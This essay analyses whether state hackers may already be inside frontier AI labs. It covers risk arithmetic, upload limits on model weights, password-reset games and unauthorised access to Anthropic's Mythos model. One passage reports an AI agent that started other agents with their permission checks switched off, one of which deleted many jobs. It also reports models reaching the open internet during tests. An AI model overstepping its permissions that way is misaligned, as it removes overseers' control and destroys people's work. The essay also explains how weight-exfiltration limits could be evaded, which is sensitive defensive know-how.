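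Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has examined security at both companies, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about precision, but we can't tell from it whether the true rating is higher or lower, because an outside reviewer can miss good defences as well as forgotten accounts and unpatched machines. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report.

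Anthropic's own documents make the dispute less important than it sounds. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3, its current level of protection, in May 2025, it described it as protecting weights against "non-state threat actors". In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed the attackers that ASL-3 does not cover, starting with "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us", and said that stopping such attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". According to ai.rud.is, the August edition still excluded states with novel chains of zero-days, and Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets that bar.

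"Out of scope" means that Anthropic doesn't promise to stop these attackers, not that it makes no effort or that one has got in. Many state groups also rely on ordinary methods. Salt Typhoon mostly used stolen passwords and flaws for which patches had long been available, and defences built against criminals can stop those methods.

Anthropic's exclusion of "sophisticated insiders" may matter more for an intruder who is already inside. Anthropic defines them as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. A state that controls such an employee's laptop and accounts can do most of what the employee can. It doesn't need to recruit anyone and may not need a zero-day.

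Anthropic lists ten security controls for its model weights, and several limit an intruder no matter when the break-in happened. The right-hand column below is an inference from how each control works, because Anthropic keeps some details secret.

| Anthropic's control | Effect on an intruder who is already inside | What it may leave possible |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Copying terabytes takes longer and is easier to notice | Taking smaller secrets, such as training methods |
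| A second employee must approve access to weights | One stolen account is not enough | Waiting for a request that a colleague approves out of habit |
| Only approved software runs on staff devices | A newly installed backdoor should not start | Misusing approved software, or hiding on other equipment |
| Hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts | A stolen session soon stops working | Taking a new session from the employee's own machine |
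| Sensitive operations only from approved locations | Stolen credentials fail on the intruder's computers | Working through a machine inside the lab |

These controls would make a stolen password from 2024 much less useful, and none of them depends on having the best model. They do less to stop an intruder who works through an employee's machine, because the requests then come from the right account, device and place. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. That is sensible if the caveats would help a thief, but it means outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

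Anthropic also expects security to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies. It also says AI capability is improving faster than defences, so attackers become more sophisticated faster than labs can prepare. This counts somewhat against the view that better models favour the defender, since Anthropic has had early access to some of the best ones.

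Theft also becomes more attractive as labs close the legal and semi-legal ways of copying a model. One such way is distillation, or training one model on another's answers, which requires neither a break-in nor the weights. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has accused seven Chinese AI developers of distillation since February 2026. If labs manage to block it, a Chinese government that wants American capabilities will have more reason to steal the weights.

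### Gladstone's claim that China is already inside

Harris and Harris of Gladstone AI concluded in 2025 that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to the top American labs. Their public evidence is mostly circumstantial: China badly wants the technology, its hackers have succeeded against harder targets, the labs' security is poor, and Beijing can pressure Chinese citizens who work at the labs or their relatives. They also relied on their own, mostly anonymous interviews.

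According to Perrigo's article in TIME, a former OpenAI researcher described in an interview two weaknesses that could have let an attacker steal models, one of which staff had reported on an internal chat channel months before anyone dealt with it. OpenAI replied that the claims seemed outdated. An unfixed weakness is good evidence that a spy could have got in, but the article doesn't report that one did.

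Motive and opportunity suggest that China has probably tried to break into frontier labs. Chinese groups have read the US commerce secretary's email and got into at least nine American phone companies, and a frontier lab is a younger organization than those victims and possibly a more valuable target. The labs say they can't reliably stop a determined state, so at least one attempt has probably succeeded.

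The claim that China is probably inside the labs can be true of the group without being true of any particular lab, and the two claims are easy to confuse. Suppose there are five labs, each with an independent 30 percent chance of containing a Chinese foothold. The chance that at least one is compromised is then 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵), even though each lab is more likely clean than not. The 30 percent is invented, and the real chances would be linked because the labs share suppliers.

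"Access" could mean access to one researcher's email account, a supplier's customer list or a server that holds weights. The circumstantial evidence makes access to a researcher's email quite likely. It is much weaker evidence of access to weights, because hackers would have to get past the controls that labs concentrate around them.

Chinese companies' use of distillation is a little evidence against widespread theft of model weights, since they would have less reason to collect thousands of Claude's answers if they could run Claude themselves. But an intelligence agency that had stolen the weights might not share them with companies, for fear that a leak would reveal the theft. An agency might also have access to a lab's systems and not yet have taken anything.

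### Why silence proves little

The labs have not announced a state intrusion, but this is weak evidence that none has occurred if most intrusions stay secret. In the earlier invented example, 30 of 100 labs have an intruder. If one in ten of those intrusions became public within a few years, 97 labs would have no known intrusion, but 27 of them would still have an intruder. A lab with no reported intrusion would therefore have a 28 percent chance of having an intruder, only slightly below the original 30 percent.

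Detection is the first obstacle, and two episodes involving Anthropic's AI agents suggest how much can go unseen. In one, described by ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone, but a spy on the same cluster would have taken care not to delete anything.

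In the other episode, Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its models had reached the open internet during tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and did not find a January incident until August. An earlier review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents, after which the office of Texas congressman Greg Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether those were the only ones. A lab would have even more trouble giving that assurance about spies, because Anthropic had the records and its own models to read them, and it was not looking for foreign professionals who knew how to clear a log.

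A lab that finds an intruder may not disclose it. OpenAI's 2023 break-in became public more than a year later, and only because a newspaper reported it. Investigators may ask a victim to say nothing while they watch the intruder, as federal officials did with the utility in Littleton. The lab's lawyers and investors will have their own reasons to be cautious about disclosure.

Disclosure rules cover only some intrusions. California's frontier AI law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but access to or theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. In a June 2026 proposal for federal rules, Anthropic (2026) included any "unauthorized exfiltration" of a covered model's weights, which would be a clear improvement. That definition would still exclude a dormant backdoor that had not been used to steal weights.

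Finding no sign of a spy is not evidence that one is present. A lab without spies would look the same, and a claim that treats every lack of evidence as a sign of a skilled intruder can never be disproved.

### What would count as evidence against a foothold

A useful test is one that a compromised lab would probably fail. The lab could hire a team to plant harmless backdoors, fake accounts and altered settings around its network, without telling the people who hunt for intruders. If the hunters found 18 of 20, a later search that found nothing would be fairly reassuring about footholds of those kinds, but if they found only four, that later search would mean very little. Anthropic has allowed something similar for its monitoring of AI agents. An employee of the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking the system in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has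 since fixed.

Decoys can also help. The lab can leave a password in an old chat thread, or a file that looks like model weights on a server, and raise an alarm if anyone uses the password or opens the file. Employees have no reason to do either, so there are few false alarms. A year without an alarm is some evidence that nobody is exploring the network, though an intruder who is waiting, or who already has what they need, won't set one off.

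Evidence against theft is easier to find than evidence against a foothold. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, and reliable counters on every route out show at most 100 gigabytes of unexplained traffic a month. Copying the whole file would take at least 20 months. If the lab finished training the model a year ago, nobody has taken a complete copy by those routes. The check would also have to cover the lab's backups and its cloud suppliers' copies, and the lab couldn't rely on a counter running on a device that the intruder controls.

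The best evidence might come from the hackers' own records. In February 2024, someone leaked internal files from I-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for the government, and the files named many of its victims. Western intelligence agencies presumably get similar material without publishing it, so they may know much more than the labs do about which labs China has broken into. But an agency that found nothing would have seen only some of China's hacking groups, and it would be unlikely to announce that a lab had not been breached.

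### Spy-catchers and a six-week delay

The labs are preparing for spies with staff monitoring and office access controls, which have little to do with software flaws. Constantin, relaying another Financial Times report, writes that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divides its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building where the company's most advanced AI team works.

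Most of these measures are aimed at human spies, such as a future Linwei Ding, and would do little about a backdoor on a firewall. The intelligence hires may be more useful than the turnstiles, because victims of state hackers often learn of the intrusion from the government. People with the right clearances can receive classified warnings and know whom to call. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, still sees a mismatch between the labs' warnings about AI and their spending on security. She thinks the government should require more.

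Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The aim was to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). Smaller experiments continue. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and nothing public contradicts this. His statement can cover only incidents Anthropic knows about, so it is not evidence that the company has no intruder.

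Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay's value for security depends on how Anthropic uses the time, so this estimate is a poor guide to it. Six weeks is much shorter than the months that CISA's evictions took after SolarWinds, but it is long enough to replace credentials, inspect the most important servers and even go offline for several days. The delay is also a convenient time for this work because Anthropic hasn't started training the model, so there are no weights to steal yet.

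## How much a model lead is worth if a foothold exists

A lab with six quiet weeks before its next training run could spend them closing ways in or dealing with intruders who may already be inside. Nobody has good enough data to say how to divide the time, but a short calculation shows what the best split depends on.

### Two routes to the weights

Let q be the chance that a state already has a foothold in the lab. Let a be the chance that a state with a foothold uses it to steal the weights within the next year, and let b be the chance that someone steals them in that year through a new break-in. The chance of theft through an old foothold is then qa. If the two routes are independent, the lab avoids both with probability (1 − qa)(1 − b), so:

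total risk = 1 − (1 − qa)(1 − b)

Nobody has measured q, a or b at any lab, so the values here are illustrative. If q is 0.3, a is 0.5 and b is 0.4, a lab's total risk is 49 percent. If a model lead helps the lab fix enough flaws to reduce b to 0.1, the risk drops to 23.5 percent. But even if b fell to zero, the risk would still be 15 percent, because qa is 0.15.

At a less secure lab, where q and a are both 0.8, the same lead reduces the risk only from 78.4 to 67.6 percent.

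Cutting b reduces the total risk by the size of the cut multiplied by (1 − qa). At a lab that was certainly clean, cutting b from 40 to 10 percent would reduce the total by 30 percentage points. The same cut reduces it by 25.5 points at the first lab and 10.8 at the second. A foothold therefore has to be both likely and dangerous to remove most of the lead's value. Anyone who dismisses early access because of old footholds is assuming a lab like the second.

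Work on old footholds is also worth more after a lead has closed the new ways in. At the first lab, halving *a* saves 4.5 points before the lead and 6.75 points after it.

The least certain input is q. In the 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey said of state theft from AI companies, "I expect it has already happened." This is an informed opinion, since Jeffrey had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022. The talk's best evidence was that most of the targets in leaked NSA records had never been publicly identified as victims. That is a good reason not to set q near zero, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 0.2 and 0.8.

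### Where independence fails

The two routes are not independent. A state with a good foothold has little reason to risk a new break-in, which might alert the lab, but a lab with poor logs and old passwords is more exposed to both routes. This dependence can't change the total risk much. The total would be qa + b if the two thefts never happened in the same year, and the larger of qa and b if they overlapped as much as possible. The first lab's risk is therefore between 40 and 55 percent before the lead and between 15 and 25 percent after it.

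More importantly, the lead may lower a as well as b, because the lab can fix flaws that an existing intruder was relying on and use AI to search for footholds. If the lead cuts b and also lowers a from 0.5 to 0.3, the first lab's risk falls to about 18 percent. The 15 percent floor applies only if the lab uses its lead solely to keep new intruders out.

### Slowing the weights down

Containment lowers the value of a foothold without evicting the intruders. For model weights, the most promising method is to limit how much data can leave the network, because the files are so large. Two terabytes of weights can leave in about 4.4 hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, the transfer would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, and the model would be badly out of date by then.

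Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025 and called them "preliminary". They restrict how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic eventually aims to set the limits so low that even a thief who had compromised much of the rest of the company, such as an intruder with an old foothold, would find it very hard to finish stealing the weights before someone noticed. Setting up the limits also made Anthropic work out what data normally leaves its systems, which helped it detect intruders.

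A lab can't limit all its outgoing data to a gigabyte, because it sells its models' answers and has to send them to customers. If 100 million customers each receive 2,000 words a day, at about six bytes a word, the lab sends out 1.2 terabytes of text a day.

A lab can limit how much data each group of servers sends out. If 1,000 groups share the work equally, each needs to send only 1.2 gigabytes a day. At that limit, a thief who controlled one group and sent pieces of the model's weights instead of answers would need more than four years to get them all out. To finish in a week, the thief would have to take over about 240 groups and cut off some 24 million customers, who would complain.

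Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* similarly compares the size of a model with the total data its servers must send over its lifetime. The post adds that even if a strict upload limit proves unworkable, a thief would still need a substantial share of the outgoing bandwidth, which might be a serious obstacle.

A thief can shorten the wait by storing each of the model's numbers less precisely. This can shrink the file to about a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality, cutting the 2,000 days to 500. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the model out on a disk.

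Limits on outgoing data also help against new intruders, who have to get the file out too. The table is based on a guess that good limits halve both a and b, which allows a comparison with the lead.

| | Lab with q = 0.3 and a = 0.5 | Lab with q = 0.8 and a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (b = 0.4) | 49.0% | 78.4% |
| Model lead only (b = 0.1) | 23.5% | 67.6% |
| Limits only (a halved, b = 0.2) | 26.0% | 45.6% |
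| Both (a halved, b = 0.05) | 12.1% | 35.4% |

At the first lab, the limits help nearly as much as the model lead, and at the second they help far more than the lead. A lab also doesn't need the best model to use them.

### When the intruder can change the limit

A limit on outgoing data is often a setting on a network device, and an intruder with administrative rights can raise it. They could also exempt one address from the limit or falsify the traffic counter. Salt Typhoon's hackers did something similar when they added their own addresses to the allowlists on carriers' routers.

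Labs sometimes have to move weights in bulk, for example to a new data centre, so they need a way to make exceptions to their limit on outbound data. A careful intruder with an engineer's account could request an exception, or wait for a legitimate transfer and divert a copy. The traffic would then look like a transfer the security team was expecting.

The lab can protect the limit by keeping its ordinary administrators from changing it. The best version is probably a device that physically can't send faster than a fixed rate and that nobody can adjust remotely, so an intruder would need a person in the building. A weaker version gives control of the limit to a separate team with its own login system and requires two people to approve every change.

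Hardware like this takes time to design, buy and install. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on requirements that labs have to plan years in advance, such as new buildings and hardware purchases. A lab that discovers an intruder can't have such a facility ready within a month, however good its model is.

Governments can also lower *a* by making states afraid to use the access they have. The experts who ranked priorities for Gekker and colleagues rated a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the most important. Deterrence could work no matter how long an intruder has been inside, but only if the government could tell which state was responsible, and it might not detect a quiet theft at all.

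### Secrets that fit in a message

Besides model weights, labs have research secrets worth stealing, such as a better way to select training data or a method that makes training cheaper. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study that drew on 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that some of the most valuable secrets are very small. Their example is the attention mechanism behind today's language models, an idea that could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

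Even a large secret is small compared with a traffic limit. A complete training system might have 50,000 lines of code, which is two megabytes at 40 characters a line. A connection limited to one gigabyte a day can carry that in about three minutes, and the transfer would not trigger an alarm set to detect terabytes.

Research secrets are also spread across code, documents, chat threads and people's memories, so requiring two employees to approve access to the weights doesn't protect them. For an intruder who can already read engineers' messages, the value of a may be close to 1. If a is 0.9 at the first lab, the risk of losing research secrets is at least 27 percent, however low b is.

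Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain such secrets. Their experts thought methods involving people, including those that rely on ordinary carelessness, were highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. Finding software flaws does little to stop these methods.

Their main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each secret is on fewer machines and fewer people know the whole. This would help against an old foothold, because a laptop that an intruder compromised in 2024 would reveal one team's work instead of everyone's. At the stricter levels, though, the lab would need isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Researchers make slower progress when they can't talk freely to each other, so a lab could lose part of its model lead by protecting the secrets behind it.

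A thief can run stolen weights at once, but needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen training method. A state with its own AI companies has all of these to some degree, and it can apply the method to every model it trains afterwards.

### The FlipIt game

The calculation so far covers a single year and treats a foothold as either present or absent. In practice, an intruder may lose access and regain it several times. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this kind of contest as a game. The researchers worked at MIT and the security company RSA, which had suffered a serious break-in in 2011.

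A defender and an attacker compete for control of one resource, such as a password or a server. Each has a button that always gives them control when pressed. Neither can see who has control, or when the other last pressed, without pressing. A player's score is the time they spend in control minus a penalty for each press, so neither wants to press all the time.

In the simplest version, each player presses at regular intervals, starting at a random time. For example, the defender might reset everything every 30 days and the attacker might break back in every 90.

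1. The attacker presses once in every 90 days, so the chance of a press in any given 30-day gap between resets is 30/90, or one third.
2. When this happens, the press is equally likely to come at any point in the gap. On average the attacker keeps control for half of it, or 15 days.
3. The attacker's share of the time is therefore 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, or about 17 percent.

In general, if the defender resets every D days and the attacker returns every A days, with D no larger than A, the attacker has control for D/(2A) of the time. If A is smaller than D, the defender has control for A/(2D) of the time and the attacker has it for the rest. For example, an attacker who returns every 30 days against a defender who resets every 90 has control for five sixths of the time.

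The formula lets us compare a model lead with more frequent resets. If the lab resets every month and the attacker gets back in every 90 days, the attacker has access 17 percent of the time. A model lead that closes many ways in might stretch those 90 days to 360, which would cut the share to about 4 percent. Resetting every week would cut it by roughly the same amount, even if the attacker still returned every 90 days. AI can make frequent resets much cheaper, and a public model may be good enough for that.

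A defender who resets systems often enough can even make the attacker give up. Suppose a break-in is worthwhile to the attacker only if it gives at least 20 days of control. If the defender resets more often than every 40 days, the average break-in will give less than that, and the attacker will have no reason to attack. The 20-day figure is probably too hopeful for a frontier lab. A state might consider one hour of access worth a whole campaign, and the lab would then have to reset everything every two hours to deter it.

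Timing matters as well as speed. An intruder can learn that a password has changed by trying to log in. If the lab always resets passwords on the first of the month, the intruder can come back on the second and keep control almost until the next reset. Van Dijk and colleagues show that unpredictable gaps between resets work better against an attacker who learns the time of each reset. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied lessons from the game to resetting passwords, replacing cryptographic keys and rebuilding virtual machines.

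A network has many things worth controlling, and a later paper, *FlipThem*, extends the game to several resources at once. With several targets, the attacker can hold a useful position for much more than a sixth of the time. If an intruder needs only one of five servers, and controls each a sixth of the time independently of the others, they control at least one about 60 percent of the time.

### Copied weights and surviving implants

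FlipIt rewards players for time in control, so it suits an intruder who wants to keep reading email. The paper models attackers who want lasting control rather than a "one-time mission", but stealing weights can be one. If the weights can be copied out in 4.4 hours, an intruder who has control one day in six has far more time than they need, and the lab can't undo the theft by regaining control afterwards.

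A limit on outgoing data makes the game relevant again, because the thief then needs control for a long time. At one gigabyte a day, the theft takes 2,000 days of control. If the thief has control only a sixth of the time, it would take about 33 years. Frequent resets and a slow connection make each other much more useful.

The game also assumes that a reset always removes the attacker. A real reset may miss a compromised account or leave an implant in a server's firmware. van Dijk and colleagues suggest a more realistic variant, in which reinstalling a machine's software removes an attacker who used a zero-day but patching it does not. Even then, an implant in the firmware can survive the reinstall.

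If the attacker breaks in every 90 days, and one break-in in ten leaves an implant that no reset removes, the first such implant will appear after about two and a half years on average. From then on the attacker always has control, and the one-sixth share no longer applies. Monthly resets are therefore not enough without an occasional deeper inspection or clean rebuild.

### Months against years

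Anthropic expected its lead with Mythos Preview to last 6 to 12 months, while the BRICKSTORM hackers typically stayed hidden for more than a year and Volt Typhoon, in some cases, for five years or more. An intruder that patient can stay hidden for a lab's entire lead and act after it ends.

The risk formula was for a lead that lasted all year. If the lead lasts only six months and the chance of a new break-in then returns to its old level, the first lab's risk for the year is about 37.5 percent instead of 23.5 percent.

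This is somewhat too pessimistic, because flaws patched during the lead stay patched after it ends. A lab that remains ahead also gets a new lead with each new model, and can search its old logs again each time. But the lab can't measure its lead over a particular state, which may be shorter than its lead over public models. It would be safer to assume the lead is short and use it first for work with lasting results, such as patches and clean logins.

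### An intruder who has the model too

The lab has no model lead over an intruder who can use its best model from an employee's account. The model's answers would look like normal traffic under the limits on outgoing data described above.

The contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026 seem to be the group that Bloomberg reported on that month. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that a few people in a private Discord chat, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor, got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it. They guessed its location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* specifies that they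 guessed its web address.

The group reportedly used the model continuously, but not for attacks. Information from an earlier theft at a different company helped outsiders reach a new model on its first day. Patching the flaws that Mythos Preview found would not have made that information secret again.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, concluded that if "some random Discord online forum" could get in, China already had. That is a guess, and the Discord case can't confirm it. He made a stronger point that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had legitimate access, so a state could go through any of them. If each partner had a 2 percent chance of containing a state intruder who could use the model, the chance of at least one would be about 64 percent with 50 partners and 98 percent with 200. The 2 percent is invented, but the increase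 from 50 to 200 partners is close to the programme's actual growth in June. New partners can fix more software, but they also give a state more ways to reach the model.

The one report of Chinese access is Albergotti (2026), *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. It cites a single unnamed person who said the June restrictions were partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how it got in. Anthropic said the White House had not raised the subject in their talks about the restrictions. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, instead attributed the restrictions to someone finding a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version. The report justifies further investigation, but it is too little evidence for a conclusion.

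Intruders can also take the results of the lab's work without touching the model. Thousands of the open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported still have no known patch, and the reports explain where each flaw is and often how to trigger it. An intruder who can read them has a list of ways into other organisations, and perhaps into other parts of the lab. The better the lab's model is at finding flaws, the longer that list gets until the maintainers patch them. Fortune (2026) drew a similar lesson from the Discord case, reporting that AI finds and exploits flaws so fast that defenders may be left exposed.

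This makes b depend on q, which is another way independence can fail. Suppose any intruder with a foothold in the first lab can use its model or its list of flaws, so that b stays at 0.4 with a foothold and falls to 0.1 only without one. The total risk with the lead is then 28 percent, compared with 23.5 percent if the intruder couldn't share the lead. The lead is still worth having, but a lab could keep more of its value by storing its list of unpatched flaws away from its ordinary network and checking who is using its newest model and for what.

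### Each new model is a new secret

A lab with a long-standing intruder can still protect its next model, because that model doesn't exist yet. If the lab evicts the intruder before training finishes, the intruder would have to break in again to steal the finished weights, and the lab's model lead then helps prevent that.

Evicting an intruder late can still help a lot. If an intruder has an even chance of stealing each model a lab trains, the chance of losing at least one of four models is about 94 percent. If the lab evicts the intruder after the first model, and the eviction holds, the chance is 50 percent, and the three later models are safe from that foothold. An eviction that takes a year can therefore be worth the effort, because it protects next year's model even though it comes too late for this year's.

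Stolen research secrets can stay useful after a lab builds a stronger model, because the methods behind the old model usually go into the new one as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some discoveries give an advantage for only weeks, while others may remain valuable for years, and that a good training method can work across several generations of models. An intruder who steals the methods may be able to help build a rival to a model they never accessed.

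But stolen methods also go out of date. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace continued, a thief who relied entirely on methods stolen two years earlier would need about eight times as much computing power as the lab to get the same result. In practice the thief would also learn from public research and its own engineers, so the gap would be smaller. The lab would still be better off than if the intruder had stayed and kept stealing each improvement.
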